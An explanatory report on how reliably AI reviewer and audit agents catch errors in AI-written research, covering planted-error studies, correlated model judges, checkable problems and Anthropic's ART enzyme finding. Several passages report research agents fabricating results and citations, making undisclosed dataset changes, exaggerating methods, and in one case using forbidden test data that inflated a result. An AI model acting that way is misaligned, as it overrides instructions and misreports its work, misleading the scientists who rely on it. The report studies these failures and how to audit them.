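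Audit agents investigate only when a scientist asks, so what they find depends partly on the questions. A biologist who asks "where does the 2.3 come from?" will get a line from the log, but asking whether age or tissue quality could explain the difference might reveal that gene X has nothing to do with SMA.

### Ranking ideas by plausibility

Co-Scientist mainly produces hypotheses, so its reviewers usually have no finished analysis to check. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which ran on Gemini 2.0. Its reflection agent first discards obviously weak ideas without searching the literature, then reviews the rest with a web search. In a deeper review, it breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and judges each separately. It can also work through a proposed mechanism or experiment step by step, looking for points where it might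 fail.

For example, the idea that an existing drug could treat SMA by lowering the activity of gene X assumes that the drug reaches the spinal cord, that it affects gene X there, and that gene X contributes to the disease. The reflection agent might find a paper showing that the drug never enters the nervous system, which would refute the idea. If it found nothing, the idea would remain untested.

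A ranking agent then runs a tournament. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200 on the Elo system, which chess players use. The top hypotheses meet in pairs in simulated debates between scientists, while the others get a shorter comparison, and a language model picks each winner. In the standard form of the system, the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

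where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. This is the chance that the model will prefer it, not the chance that it is true.

Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers tended to be correct more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is evidence that the ratings are informative when experts already know the answer, but the model may be much worse at picking the better of two new ideas about SMA.

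The reflection agent can catch an invented reference or a false assumption behind a hypothesis, but not a missing step or swapped labels in an analysis nobody has run. A highly rated hypothesis still has to be tested before it counts as a finding.

### What users and developers report

Early users of Claude Science liked being able to see where results came from. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists who had used it. Kelvin Lau of the Swiss Federal Technology Institute of Lausanne said the application showed its code and reasons at each step. Stephen Francis of the University of California, San Francisco, said early testers had asked for a "replication" button to check the AI's output sceptically, and that the button had noticeably improved accuracy. This description does not make clear whether the button actually repeated any analyses.

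Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, used Claude Science to write long literature reviews, pairing each writing agent with a reviewer agent that checks accuracy and citations. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this method has produced about ten reviews, many of them over 100 pages. Lecoq told Mackenzie that the reviews still contained occasional mistakes and researchers had to check them carefully. He also said the system needed to get better at judging the quality of the papers it read. A reviewer agent can confirm that a cited study supports a claim and still miss that the study was badly designed.

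These accounts are encouraging, but none includes an error count. Anthropic gave at least Francis and Lecoq early access, and people who find a tool useful are more likely to keep using it. Anthropic reports that Francis's group independently validated Claude Science's results. This validation is better evidence for the group's own analyses than for the reviewer, because it doesn't show which errors the reviewer caught or missed.

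The measured claims come from the systems' developers. Google's researchers designed both ScientistOne and the audit on which it beat its competitors. Ma and colleagues tested their own system, PRAXIS, and Queen and colleagues tested theirs, DiscoveryAgent. Google found that Co-Scientist produced better hypotheses than human experts on 15 research goals, but this finding used the system's own ratings, which Gottweis and colleagues warn may not match accuracy or scientists' preferences. Anthropic and Phylo describe their reviewers but give no detection rates.

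Developers' summaries can also differ from their own records. Meng and Pfister give "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of the impressive methods that competing systems described when their code was much simpler. But in the original paper, Meng and colleagues report that phrase in a manuscript by ScientistOne itself, which the Claim Verifier had let through.

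## How many errors do reviewer agents catch?

One exaggerated phrase that slipped past the Claim Verifier doesn't tell us how many other errors it misses. To measure that, researchers usually plant errors in a report and count how many the reviewer flags. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. A reviewer can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or very high precision by flagging only the claim it is surest about. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

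$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

### Checking with and without the trace

To test DiscoveryAgent's audit agents, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report that DiscoveryAgent had written about classifying variable stars and used Claude models to falsify 25 of them. The false claims had changed numbers, inflated effects, missing caveats or invented validation steps. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a flag. The researchers ran the test with five different sets of 25 false claims.

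The auditor reached an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's structured trace and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor must have left most of the false claims unflagged when it had no trace. Some of this was probably sensible caution. The report alone may contain no sign that someone replaced one plausible number with another, and in that case "uncertain" is the right answer.

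A trace also has to be easy to search. The researchers ran the same test on reports by Kosmos and by a general coding agent, giving the auditor each system's own records, and the auditor did worse on both. The falsified Kosmos report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they needed pointed to another file instead of stating the true value. The falsified report from the coding agent left out a warning that the agent had used the same validation data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was in the records but scattered across separate experiments.

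These results come from the system's developers, who designed the trace for this kind of search. The test also makes precision look better than it would be in practice, because half of the claims were false. Suppose the auditor catches 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of true ones, which would produce the reported F1. Then 96.5% of its flags are correct when half of the claims are false, 87% when one in five is false (roughly the rate experts found in Kosmos's reports), and 59% when one in 20 is false.

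*The more you automate, the less you see* reports a similar benefit from the trace. The researchers asked a language model to detect the pitfalls they had studied, such as post-hoc selection. It was right 51% of the time with the finished paper alone (F1 of 0.48), no better than chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code (F1 of 0.75). The logs helped it detect post-hoc selection and poor choices of benchmark or metric, and the code helped it detect faulty implementations.

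Even with all the records, that auditor was wrong about a quarter of the time. It probably had a harder job than DiscoveryAgent's auditor, which received a list of specific claims to look up. An auditor looking for post-hoc selection has to notice a fault in the agent's method, even though every number in the paper may be accurate.

How many errors reviewer agents catch also depends on the kind of record they check. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) gave automated verifiers the execution logs of research projects (cited in Gusev and Bernal Neira, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). The verifiers detected nearly all the planted execution failures but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. A failed run usually leaves a plain message in the log, whereas finding a mismatch requires understanding both the paper and the code.

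### People working with an audit agent

In their other experiment, Queen and colleagues tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They started with a paper based on one of DiscoveryAgent's projects, which predicted how mutations affect proteins. They used language models to generate 75 ways to misrepresent the results, then removed duplicates and any that would be easy or almost impossible to find in the time allowed. They inserted the remaining 36 into the paper.

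Eight people each had an hour to look for errors. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code. They could search the code for keywords but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the stored trace and an audit agent that could answer questions about it.

| | Paper and code | With audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
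| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The researchers describe this as a 14-fold improvement. An improvement is plausible, but its size is very uncertain because the four people without the audit agent found one planted error between them. If they had found two, the improvement would have been sevenfold.

The ban on AI tools also limits the comparison, because most scientists checking an agent's paper today could ask an ordinary coding agent to compare the paper with the code. The experiment shows that an audit agent and its trace help more than keyword search, but not how much they would add to a coding agent. The audit agent also left most of the errors undiscovered. The average was 3.50 out of 36, or about 10%, although an hour is a short time to find 36 errors in an unfamiliar project.

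Some of the 19 reported problems that matched no planted error may have been real errors in the original paper, which an AI system wrote.

An audit agent found one serious fault that nobody had planted. The researchers had told DiscoveryAgent not to use the test data for the protein project. The audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round of research in which the download happened. The team returned to an earlier saved state, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds. The fault would have inflated the project's main result, but one case can't give a detection rate.

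### Errors planted in published papers

Larger tests use papers by human scientists, for which the reviewer usually has no trace. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were of four types (citation, numerical, mathematical and general), and each type ranged from subtle to blatant. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

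Twelve systems reviewed the papers, and a panel of three language models decided which errors each review had found. For one paper, one of the researchers made the same decisions without seeing the panel's answers and agreed with the panel 96% of the time. The table gives the share of errors that the main systems caught. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt was 978 lines of instructions.

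| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught about 50 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in both fields. The detailed prompt reduced the gap to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning, mainly by improving Gemini's results. Two small open models tuned for reviewing papers caught less than 3% of the errors. All three large models already have successors, which probably catch more.

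The researchers' own reviewer, Skepthical, caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. It combines models from three companies, checks calculations with software and retrieves the papers behind factual claims. In astrophysics it did better than GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt, but in machine learning there was no clear difference between them.

Access to tools helped only when the reviewer used them. Claude Code could run Python and download papers with either prompt. With the short prompt, it just read the paper and replied, and did worse than the same model without tools. With the detailed prompt, it wrote 21 scripts for the astrophysics papers and caught 91% of their numerical errors. But it never downloaded a cited paper, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to retrieve cited papers, caught 47%.

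This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where Claude Code caught 60% of the citation errors and Skepthical 53%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have learned this literature well enough to detect errors such as a famous method attributed to the wrong paper. Many specialised areas of biology are probably more like astrophysics in this respect, so a biologist should use a reviewer that always opens the cited papers. Such a reviewer can still miss errors in claims it doesn't select for checking, which is where most of Skepthical's missed citation errors were.

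More serious errors were not always easier to find. Among the general problems in the machine-learning papers, the capable reviewers caught 71% of the subtle ones, which were typos and repeated words, but only 45% of those at the next level of severity, which included nonexistent evidence and results that contradicted the methods. Errors at this level were the planted errors most like an agent's fabrications.

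These detection rates are higher than those of DiscoveryAgent's auditor when it had only the report, probably because the errors were different. Many of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted left a contradiction that a careful reader could find, such as percentages that add up to more than 100 or an abstract that disagrees with the results. If an agent invents a result and repeats it consistently throughout a paper, a reviewer may need the trace to find any contradiction.

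Omissions are even harder to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The missing warning in the coding agent's report and the undisclosed dataset changes by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 were also omissions.

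### How many of the flags are right?

A reviewer that raises too many false alarms wastes the scientist's time, and people may start to ignore it. To estimate how often false alarms occur, Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review copies of the papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Language models and software made these judgements, and no person checked them.

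Better detection can come with more false alarms. GPT-5.5 was given a 471-word version of the detailed prompt, which named the four types of error with brief examples. It caught 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, about as many as Skepthical. But 17% and 21% of its flags on the clean copies were false, compared with 3% and 4% for Skepthical. Skepthical's extra machinery did more to reduce false alarms than to find more errors.

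In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) had four language models look for hallucinations in machine-learning papers written by three research agents, including their own system, YouRA. Three people checked 270 of the hallucinations the models flagged and confirmed 203, a precision of 75.2%.

| Type of flag | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated methodology | 92 of 102 | 90.2% |
| Faked experimental results | 64 of 85 | 75.3% |
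| Mathematical errors | 15 of 21 | 71.4% |
| Nonexistent citations | 32 of 62 | 51.6% |

Almost half of the citation flags were wrong, perhaps because the models mistook real but unfamiliar papers for invented ones. A database lookup like PaperRaven's could settle most of these cases. The models were much better at detecting when the agent described methods it had not used, which a simple lookup cannot do.

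A fourth person rechecked 90 of the flags and reached the same verdict on 69. The results don't measure recall, because the people examined only passages that a model had flagged. The papers could contain many more hallucinations that all four models missed.

Human judgement has the same problem when researchers use it as the answer key. *Automating Reproducibility Checks Using Large Language Models* (Inbar and Tannenbaum, 2026, cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira) compared an agent with a human audit on 340 statistical claims. The two agreed on 86% of the claims, leaving about 48 disagreements. A third check found that the agent was wrong in some cases and the human audit in others, so treating the human audit as correct would have underestimated the agent.

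### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors make counting easy, but language models wrote them in most of these tests, and they may differ from natural errors, such as the mistakes an agent makes when it misunderstands a dataset. Some evidence suggests that natural errors are harder to catch. Woo and colleagues cite *SciCoQA* by Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in which even the best models found fewer than half of the real discrepancies between papers and their code. An audit agent searching a real project for unknown faults will probably have a catch rate closer to this than to 96.5%.

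Meng and Pfister describe a Google audit that also looked for natural errors, in 75 AI-written papers by ScientistOne and competing systems. The auditors reran each paper's code to check the reported score, looked up every reference, inspected the code for ways of cheating on the task, and used language models to judge whether the described method matched the code. In papers by the worst competing system, 21% of the references were to papers that don't exist. ScientistOne's papers had no such references, and rerunning its code confirmed all its reported scores.

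Those figures measure how often the papers failed. The share of errors the audit caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many errors the 75 papers contained. Rerunning code and looking up references should miss few errors of the kind they check for, since both compare the paper with something outside it. Comparing the methods with the code may miss more, because it depends on a model's judgement, and *SciCoQA* found models weak at this task.

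Reviewer agents are also better at catching some kinds of error than others. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026), which is also in Gusev and Bernal Neira's survey, had agents review 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught technical problems and faults in the code and data, but missed problems of interpretation and context. In the SMA analysis, an agent might find the swapped patient and control labels but accept the claim that gene X causes the disease. The students' human reviewers were still useful because they noticed different things.

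### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Adding another reviewer agent helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If both run on the same model, they may get the same fact about a gene wrong or overlook the same statistical problem. Different models can also share errors because developers train them on much of the same text. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) for the finding that models trained on similar data tend to be wrong together.

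In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) assembled a panel of nine model judges from seven model families. The judges made the same errors so often that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

A standard formula shows how this can happen. If *n* judges are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

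independent votes. With ρ = 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one. For nine judges to be worth two votes, ρ has to be about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes, so a laboratory that doubled the panel would gain very little. A unanimous verdict from nine models is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds.

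Different systems can still complement each other. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 errors on its own, and all the systems together caught 93. However, Litvak did not measure false positives, and combining every system's flags also combines their false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, whereas we would expect a mix of error types if the systems had missed errors independently.

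Models may also be lenient toward work by models like themselves. The survey cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which language models favoured their own outputs. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for this effect in their panel and did not find it. Each judge credited reviewers from its own company with no more detections than the other judges did. They note that the test could not detect a preference shared by all three judges.

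The best second reviewer may therefore be one that works differently from the first, even if it is less capable overall. A program that looks up every DOI can't evaluate the biology, but there is no reason to expect it to miss the same invented references as a language model. Rerunning the code is also a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the report sounds.

### What is left after review

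Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 20 of which are wrong, and a reviewer agent catches 70% of the wrong claims but also flags 10% of the right ones. It would raise 22 flags, of which 14 are real errors and eight are false alarms, and it would miss six errors. These numbers are illustrative, though 70% is close to what the better systems achieved on planted errors in papers.

If a scientist checks the 22 flags and corrects the 14 real errors, the share of wrong claims falls from 20% to 6%, and the scientist has to check only about a fifth of the claims. But if the research agent changes every flagged claim itself, it could also introduce errors into the eight that were right. The report would then contain 14 errors instead of 6.

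A second reviewer with the same rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, catches 70% of the six remaining errors and leaves about two. It also adds about seven false alarms. If it shares all of the first reviewer's blind spots, it catches none of the six. The report is then no better, but the scientist may trust it more because two reviewers have approved it.

Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose four of the 20 errors are omissions that no model detects, and each reviewer independently catches 14 of the other 16. One reviewer again leaves six errors, two leave about 4.3, and three leave about 4.0, so more reviewers would catch almost no further errors. To find the last four, the laboratory would need a different kind of check, such as repeating the analysis from the raw data or asking the person who ran the experiment what the report omits.

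## What makes a scientific problem checkable?

Reviewer agents miss some errors because they have only the record to examine. Whether anyone can find those errors depends largely on the problem. A problem is checkable if some procedure can test the answer without relying on the agent's own account, and with less effort than redoing the work. For example, a Sudoku may take an hour to fill in but only a minute to check. The claim that gene X drives SMA is nearly the reverse, because an agent can write it in a second but testing it takes months.

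### Six kinds of check

The checks below run roughly from most to least conclusive. Later checks mostly cost more, except that an expert's opinion, which comes last, is usually much cheaper than a laboratory experiment.

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A small program checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, which takes only computer time. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true, however unreliable the person or agent who wrote it.

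Lean cannot check whether the theorem as written is the one its author meant. Suppose an agent sets out to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A correct formal version states that for every number *n* there is a prime *p*, larger than *n*, such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the agent leaves out "larger than *n*", the statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *n*. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement carefully would notice that it proves only that one pair of twin primes exists.

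A proof checker also cannot judge whether a correct theorem is the one people most wanted. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The computer-checked proof solved a million-dollar prize problem. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, a *Scientific American* article did not dispute the solution but asked whether it was the result mathematicians care about most.

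In an **executable test**, a computer runs the agent's work and compares the output with something it can calculate. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an example. Claude Opus 5 had to read a file from an instrument that separates a chemical sample into its components and weighs their molecules. The manufacturer does not document the file format, so Claude worked out the encoding and used the decoded data to recalculate the totals that the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. The totals matched, and they almost certainly would not have if the decoding were wrong. The test covers only the decoding, so Claude could still have misinterpreted the peaks, or the laboratory could have loaded the wrong sample.

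**Held-out data.** Queen and colleagues had DiscoveryAgent build a program that sorts variable stars into seven types by how their brightness changes. The program reached a balanced accuracy (the average across the types) of 86.23% on a test set withheld from the agent, compared with 83.56% for a model built on expert-designed features. However, all the data came from a single sky survey, so the program might do worse on data from another telescope. Experts also supplied the labels, so the program would be marked correct for repeating an expert's mistake.

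A result can be checked against a known answer. In the chemistry trial, Claude measured the sample's purity as 96.4%, and a contract laboratory had measured 96.33%. The match is reassuring, but it was for one routine sample, and the next might be harder. This kind of comparison can't test a discovery, because nobody knows the right answer yet. It can only show how far to trust the agent that proposes the discovery.

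**Laboratory assay.** Anthropic also asked Claude to design small proteins that attach to target proteins, as many drugs do. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets. Of these, 354 bound, and 14 of the targets had at least one design that bound. Such an assay takes weeks, but it tests the claim with a physical experiment instead of against a file. It doesn't show whether a protein that binds also blocks the target's effect or would be safe in a patient. An assay can also fail to give an answer. Anthropic left a sixteenth target out of the results because the target protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately.

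**Expert judgement.** Often the only way to check an interpretation is to ask someone who knows the field. This tests whether experts find the claim plausible, but a false claim can be very plausible. For example, only one of the clinicians who rated CoDaS's sleep finding marked it down for overlapping with the depression questionnaire.

A real project usually needs several of these checks. In the SMA analysis, an executable test could confirm that the script runs correctly on artificial data with a planted difference. Data from held-out patients could then confirm that gene X is more active, and an assay could show that lowering its activity keeps nerve cells alive in a dish. Even if all three checks succeeded, the claim that gene X drives the disease in people would still rest partly on judgement.

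### Why agents have advanced fastest in mathematics

The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a cycle of conjectures and refutations. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap, while refutations in most fields still need laboratories, staff and time. The main exceptions are mathematics and computer science, where a computer can do much of the refuting.

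AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, depends on automatic scoring. A user supplies a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. The agent generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones with the highest scores, varies them and repeats the process without supervision. This can work even if most candidates are useless, as long as the scoring is quick and correct.

Some arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. Suppose only one candidate in 1,000 is right. If an agent generates 3,000 independent candidates, the chance that at least one is right is

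$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

An agent with 3,000 candidates can find the right one within an hour if a perfect check takes one second. If each check takes a week and the laboratory can run ten at a time, checking them all takes almost six years.

The biologist's check is also imperfect. Suppose an assay detects 80% of right candidates but also passes 5% of wrong ones. Of the 3,000 candidates, about three are right, so the laboratory can expect two or three true positives and about 150 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the candidates that pass are right. A second round with an independent assay would raise this to about 20% and a third to about 80%, whereas a mathematician with a proof checker needs only one round.

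Zitnik and co-authors add that slow tests limit how agents learn. An agent improves by finding out which of its ideas worked, but in biomedicine that feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy. An agent may have to keep track of a line of reasoning for months before getting a result, which may be ambiguous. They therefore want scientists to choose the experiments while the AI keeps a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it.

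One of Google DeepMind's success stories is an example of a partly informative test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is a good result for patients with few options, but it is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If the five drugs were divided at random into groups of three and two, both working drugs would land in the group of three 30% of the time. The experiment also used cells, so it doesn't show whether either drug works in patients.

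Easy checking is probably not the only reason mathematics leads. Mathematical arguments also need no equipment, and models have read a great deal of mathematics and code. Google DeepMind attributes agents' skill at programming to both the enormous amount of training data and the ease of checking. These two causes are hard to separate, because more training examples are easy to produce in fields where computers can check the work.

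Not all mathematics is easy to check, either. In February 2026, mathematicians held the first round of the First Proof challenge, which allowed a week to solve ten unpublished research problems. Google's Aletheia solved six, the best result. Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs with another that checks them in ordinary language. This is more flexible than using Lean but doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. There are already signs of this. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 027* that submissions of mathematics papers to the main preprint server rose by about 79% in the year to August 2026, while the number of expert referees did not change. Even when a computer confirms that a theorem is true, somebody still has to understand it and decide whether it matters.

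Faster laboratories would narrow the gap. Google DeepMind and others are investing in automated laboratories, but according to the essay, these are expensive, at an early stage and suited to only some fields. Automation allows work such as pipetting to continue overnight, but it doesn't make cells grow faster.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) presents the first result from the company's new biology group and shows how far an agent can get in biology before it needs a laboratory. The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses, and biotechnologists use them as tools.

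*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new reverse transcriptase systems. The team asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent did each task and a second reviewed it. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, without human input, the agents recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review.

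An agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme gene wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. ART consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, and it occurs in jumbo phages, bacteria-infecting viruses with very large genomes. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, but it has none of the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays. In CRISPR, the array stores the guides that direct the system to its targets.

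People did all the laboratory work. They found that the virus makes a set of distinct short RNAs from the array. In published data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That amount suggests the array has a function, but doesn't show what it is.

| Claim about ART | How Anthropic checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
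| Repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene | Agents read and counted stored DNA sequences | Confirmed, and easy for others to repeat |
| The array produces distinct short RNAs | People ran laboratory tests and analysed published data | Supported |
| The enzyme is active | No successful test reported | Not shown |
| The enzyme works on those RNAs | No successful test reported | Not shown |
| The system does something useful for the virus | Work continues | Function unknown |
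| Nobody had described the system before | Literature search | Anthropic knows of no earlier publication, but other biologists say they knew of the system |

The first claim is easy to check because anyone with the sequences can count the repeats. Each of the next four needs an experiment, and the experiments become harder to design further down the table. A biologist can test whether an enzyme copies RNA by supplying RNA and looking for DNA, although the enzyme may work only with its partner or under the right conditions. To find out what a system does for a virus, the biologist first has to guess what to measure. The system's function was still unknown when Anthropic updated its announcement on 28 October, five weeks after publishing it.

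In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the evidence suggests an enzyme directed by a repertoire of different RNAs. They present this as a hypothesis, so it is not a hallucination under the definition used here. The comparison with CRISPR is accurate about the layout, but in a headline many readers will take it as a claim about what the system can do.

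Biologists disagree about how much credit the search deserves. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the report and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Lucas Harrington, another biologist, wrote in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what it does. Harrington's standard is reasonable for deciding what to call a discovery, but reducing 200,000 clusters to 19 reports that a few people can read is still useful, provided the agents did not discard something better. No one has checked whether they did, because that would mean going through the rejected clusters.

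Claude carried out the 21-hour search autonomously, but scientists directed the later work that turned one of its reports into a paper. According to Anthropic's announcement, the scientists' role was limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points out that the technical report describes a second phase in which they directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

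### When the agent has already seen the answers

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing. The team used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with it. Mestre has asked whether Anthropic used those conversations to train later models. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team cannot see them. Bot Mutiny found no evidence that settles the question.

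Whether Claude found the repeats independently affects what the search shows about Claude, but not the biology, since the repeats are in the DNA regardless of who noticed them first. If the model had learned about them from the people who found them, its success would be weak evidence that it could find the next such system. Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude found the repeats independently. The session transcripts show the agent noticing the pattern in the raw sequence, and the researchers traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But the transcripts record what the agent read during the search, not everything it learned in training, so they can't rule out earlier exposure.

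Researchers call a test contaminated when the agent has had access to the answers. Suppose an agent gets 60% of new questions right and has memorised the answers to half of the questions on a test. It will score

$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 80\%$$

A laboratory that relied on this score would expect one in five answers to its own questions to be wrong, but two in five would be. An agent that had memorised every answer would score 100% regardless of its ability, so the test would provide no information about that ability. Repeating the test would not help, because the agent would still have the answers memorised.

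Contamination affects some checks more than others. A proof copied from a forgotten paper is still valid, and a copied protein still binds its target, so the check confirms the result and only the credit is in doubt. Checks against known answers or held-out data are more vulnerable because they work only if the agent could not have seen the answers. With held-out data, contamination can harm the product as well as invalidate the score, since a model tuned to its own test set may fail on new patients. Queen and colleagues found that access to benchmark data during development can undermine a project's results even when the instructions forbid it.

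Testing a system on unpublished work is the obvious way to ensure it hasn't already seen the answer. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they published, Penadés described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was the team's own, that some of the bacteria pick up tails from viruses, which let them jump between host species. Penadés asked Google whether it had accessed the unpublished work, and Google confirmed that it had not.

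This is a stronger test than one on published results, but it covers only one problem. A laboratory's earlier papers can also contain clues to its unpublished conclusion, and a scientist's description of a problem can narrow the possible answers. It would be more informative to give an agent many unpublished problems, including some its user had got wrong, and count the successes. First Proof took a step in this direction by using ten unpublished problems.

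Anthropic used a different safeguard in its protein trial. Most of the targets were standard ones with published binders, so Anthropic added two from recent competitions for which Claude was unlikely to know a successful design. It also required Claude to check that all its designs were original. The safest method is to produce the correct answer only after the agent has submitted its own, which a laboratory can do by running a new experiment.

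### Biology problems with a pass mark

Edison Scientific and FutureHouse's *The Millennium Problems for Biology* sets out twelve hard problems meant to be checkable in a laboratory. Torres reports that Samuel Rodriques, who announced them on 19 September 2026, chose only problems for which a standard laboratory can test a proposed solution against an objective endpoint within days to weeks. Finding a solution could take decades.

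One problem concerns Rubisco, the enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide. Rubisco sometimes captures oxygen instead, and the natural versions that do so least often tend to be slow. A solution must be at least as selective as the Rubisco of *Galdieria partita*, a red alga, and at least as fast as that of maize. The laboratory must measure the new enzyme side by side with the natural ones, so that a badly calibrated instrument can't produce a false success. An enzyme that meets these conditions counts as a solution whether it came from a person, an agent or luck.

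Another problem is to design enzymes that cut any chosen protein at a chosen site. The organisers would fix 20 sites in advance, and the designer would then have 24 hours to submit designs, without any laboratory work on those sites. More than 80% of the designs, or at least 17 of the 20, have to work. Under these rules, the agent can't have memorised the answers, because nobody has made the enzymes yet, and it can't test thousands of designs and report only the best. A third problem, to design an enzyme that translates proteins back into RNA or DNA, uses at least 100 random protein sequences for much the same reason.

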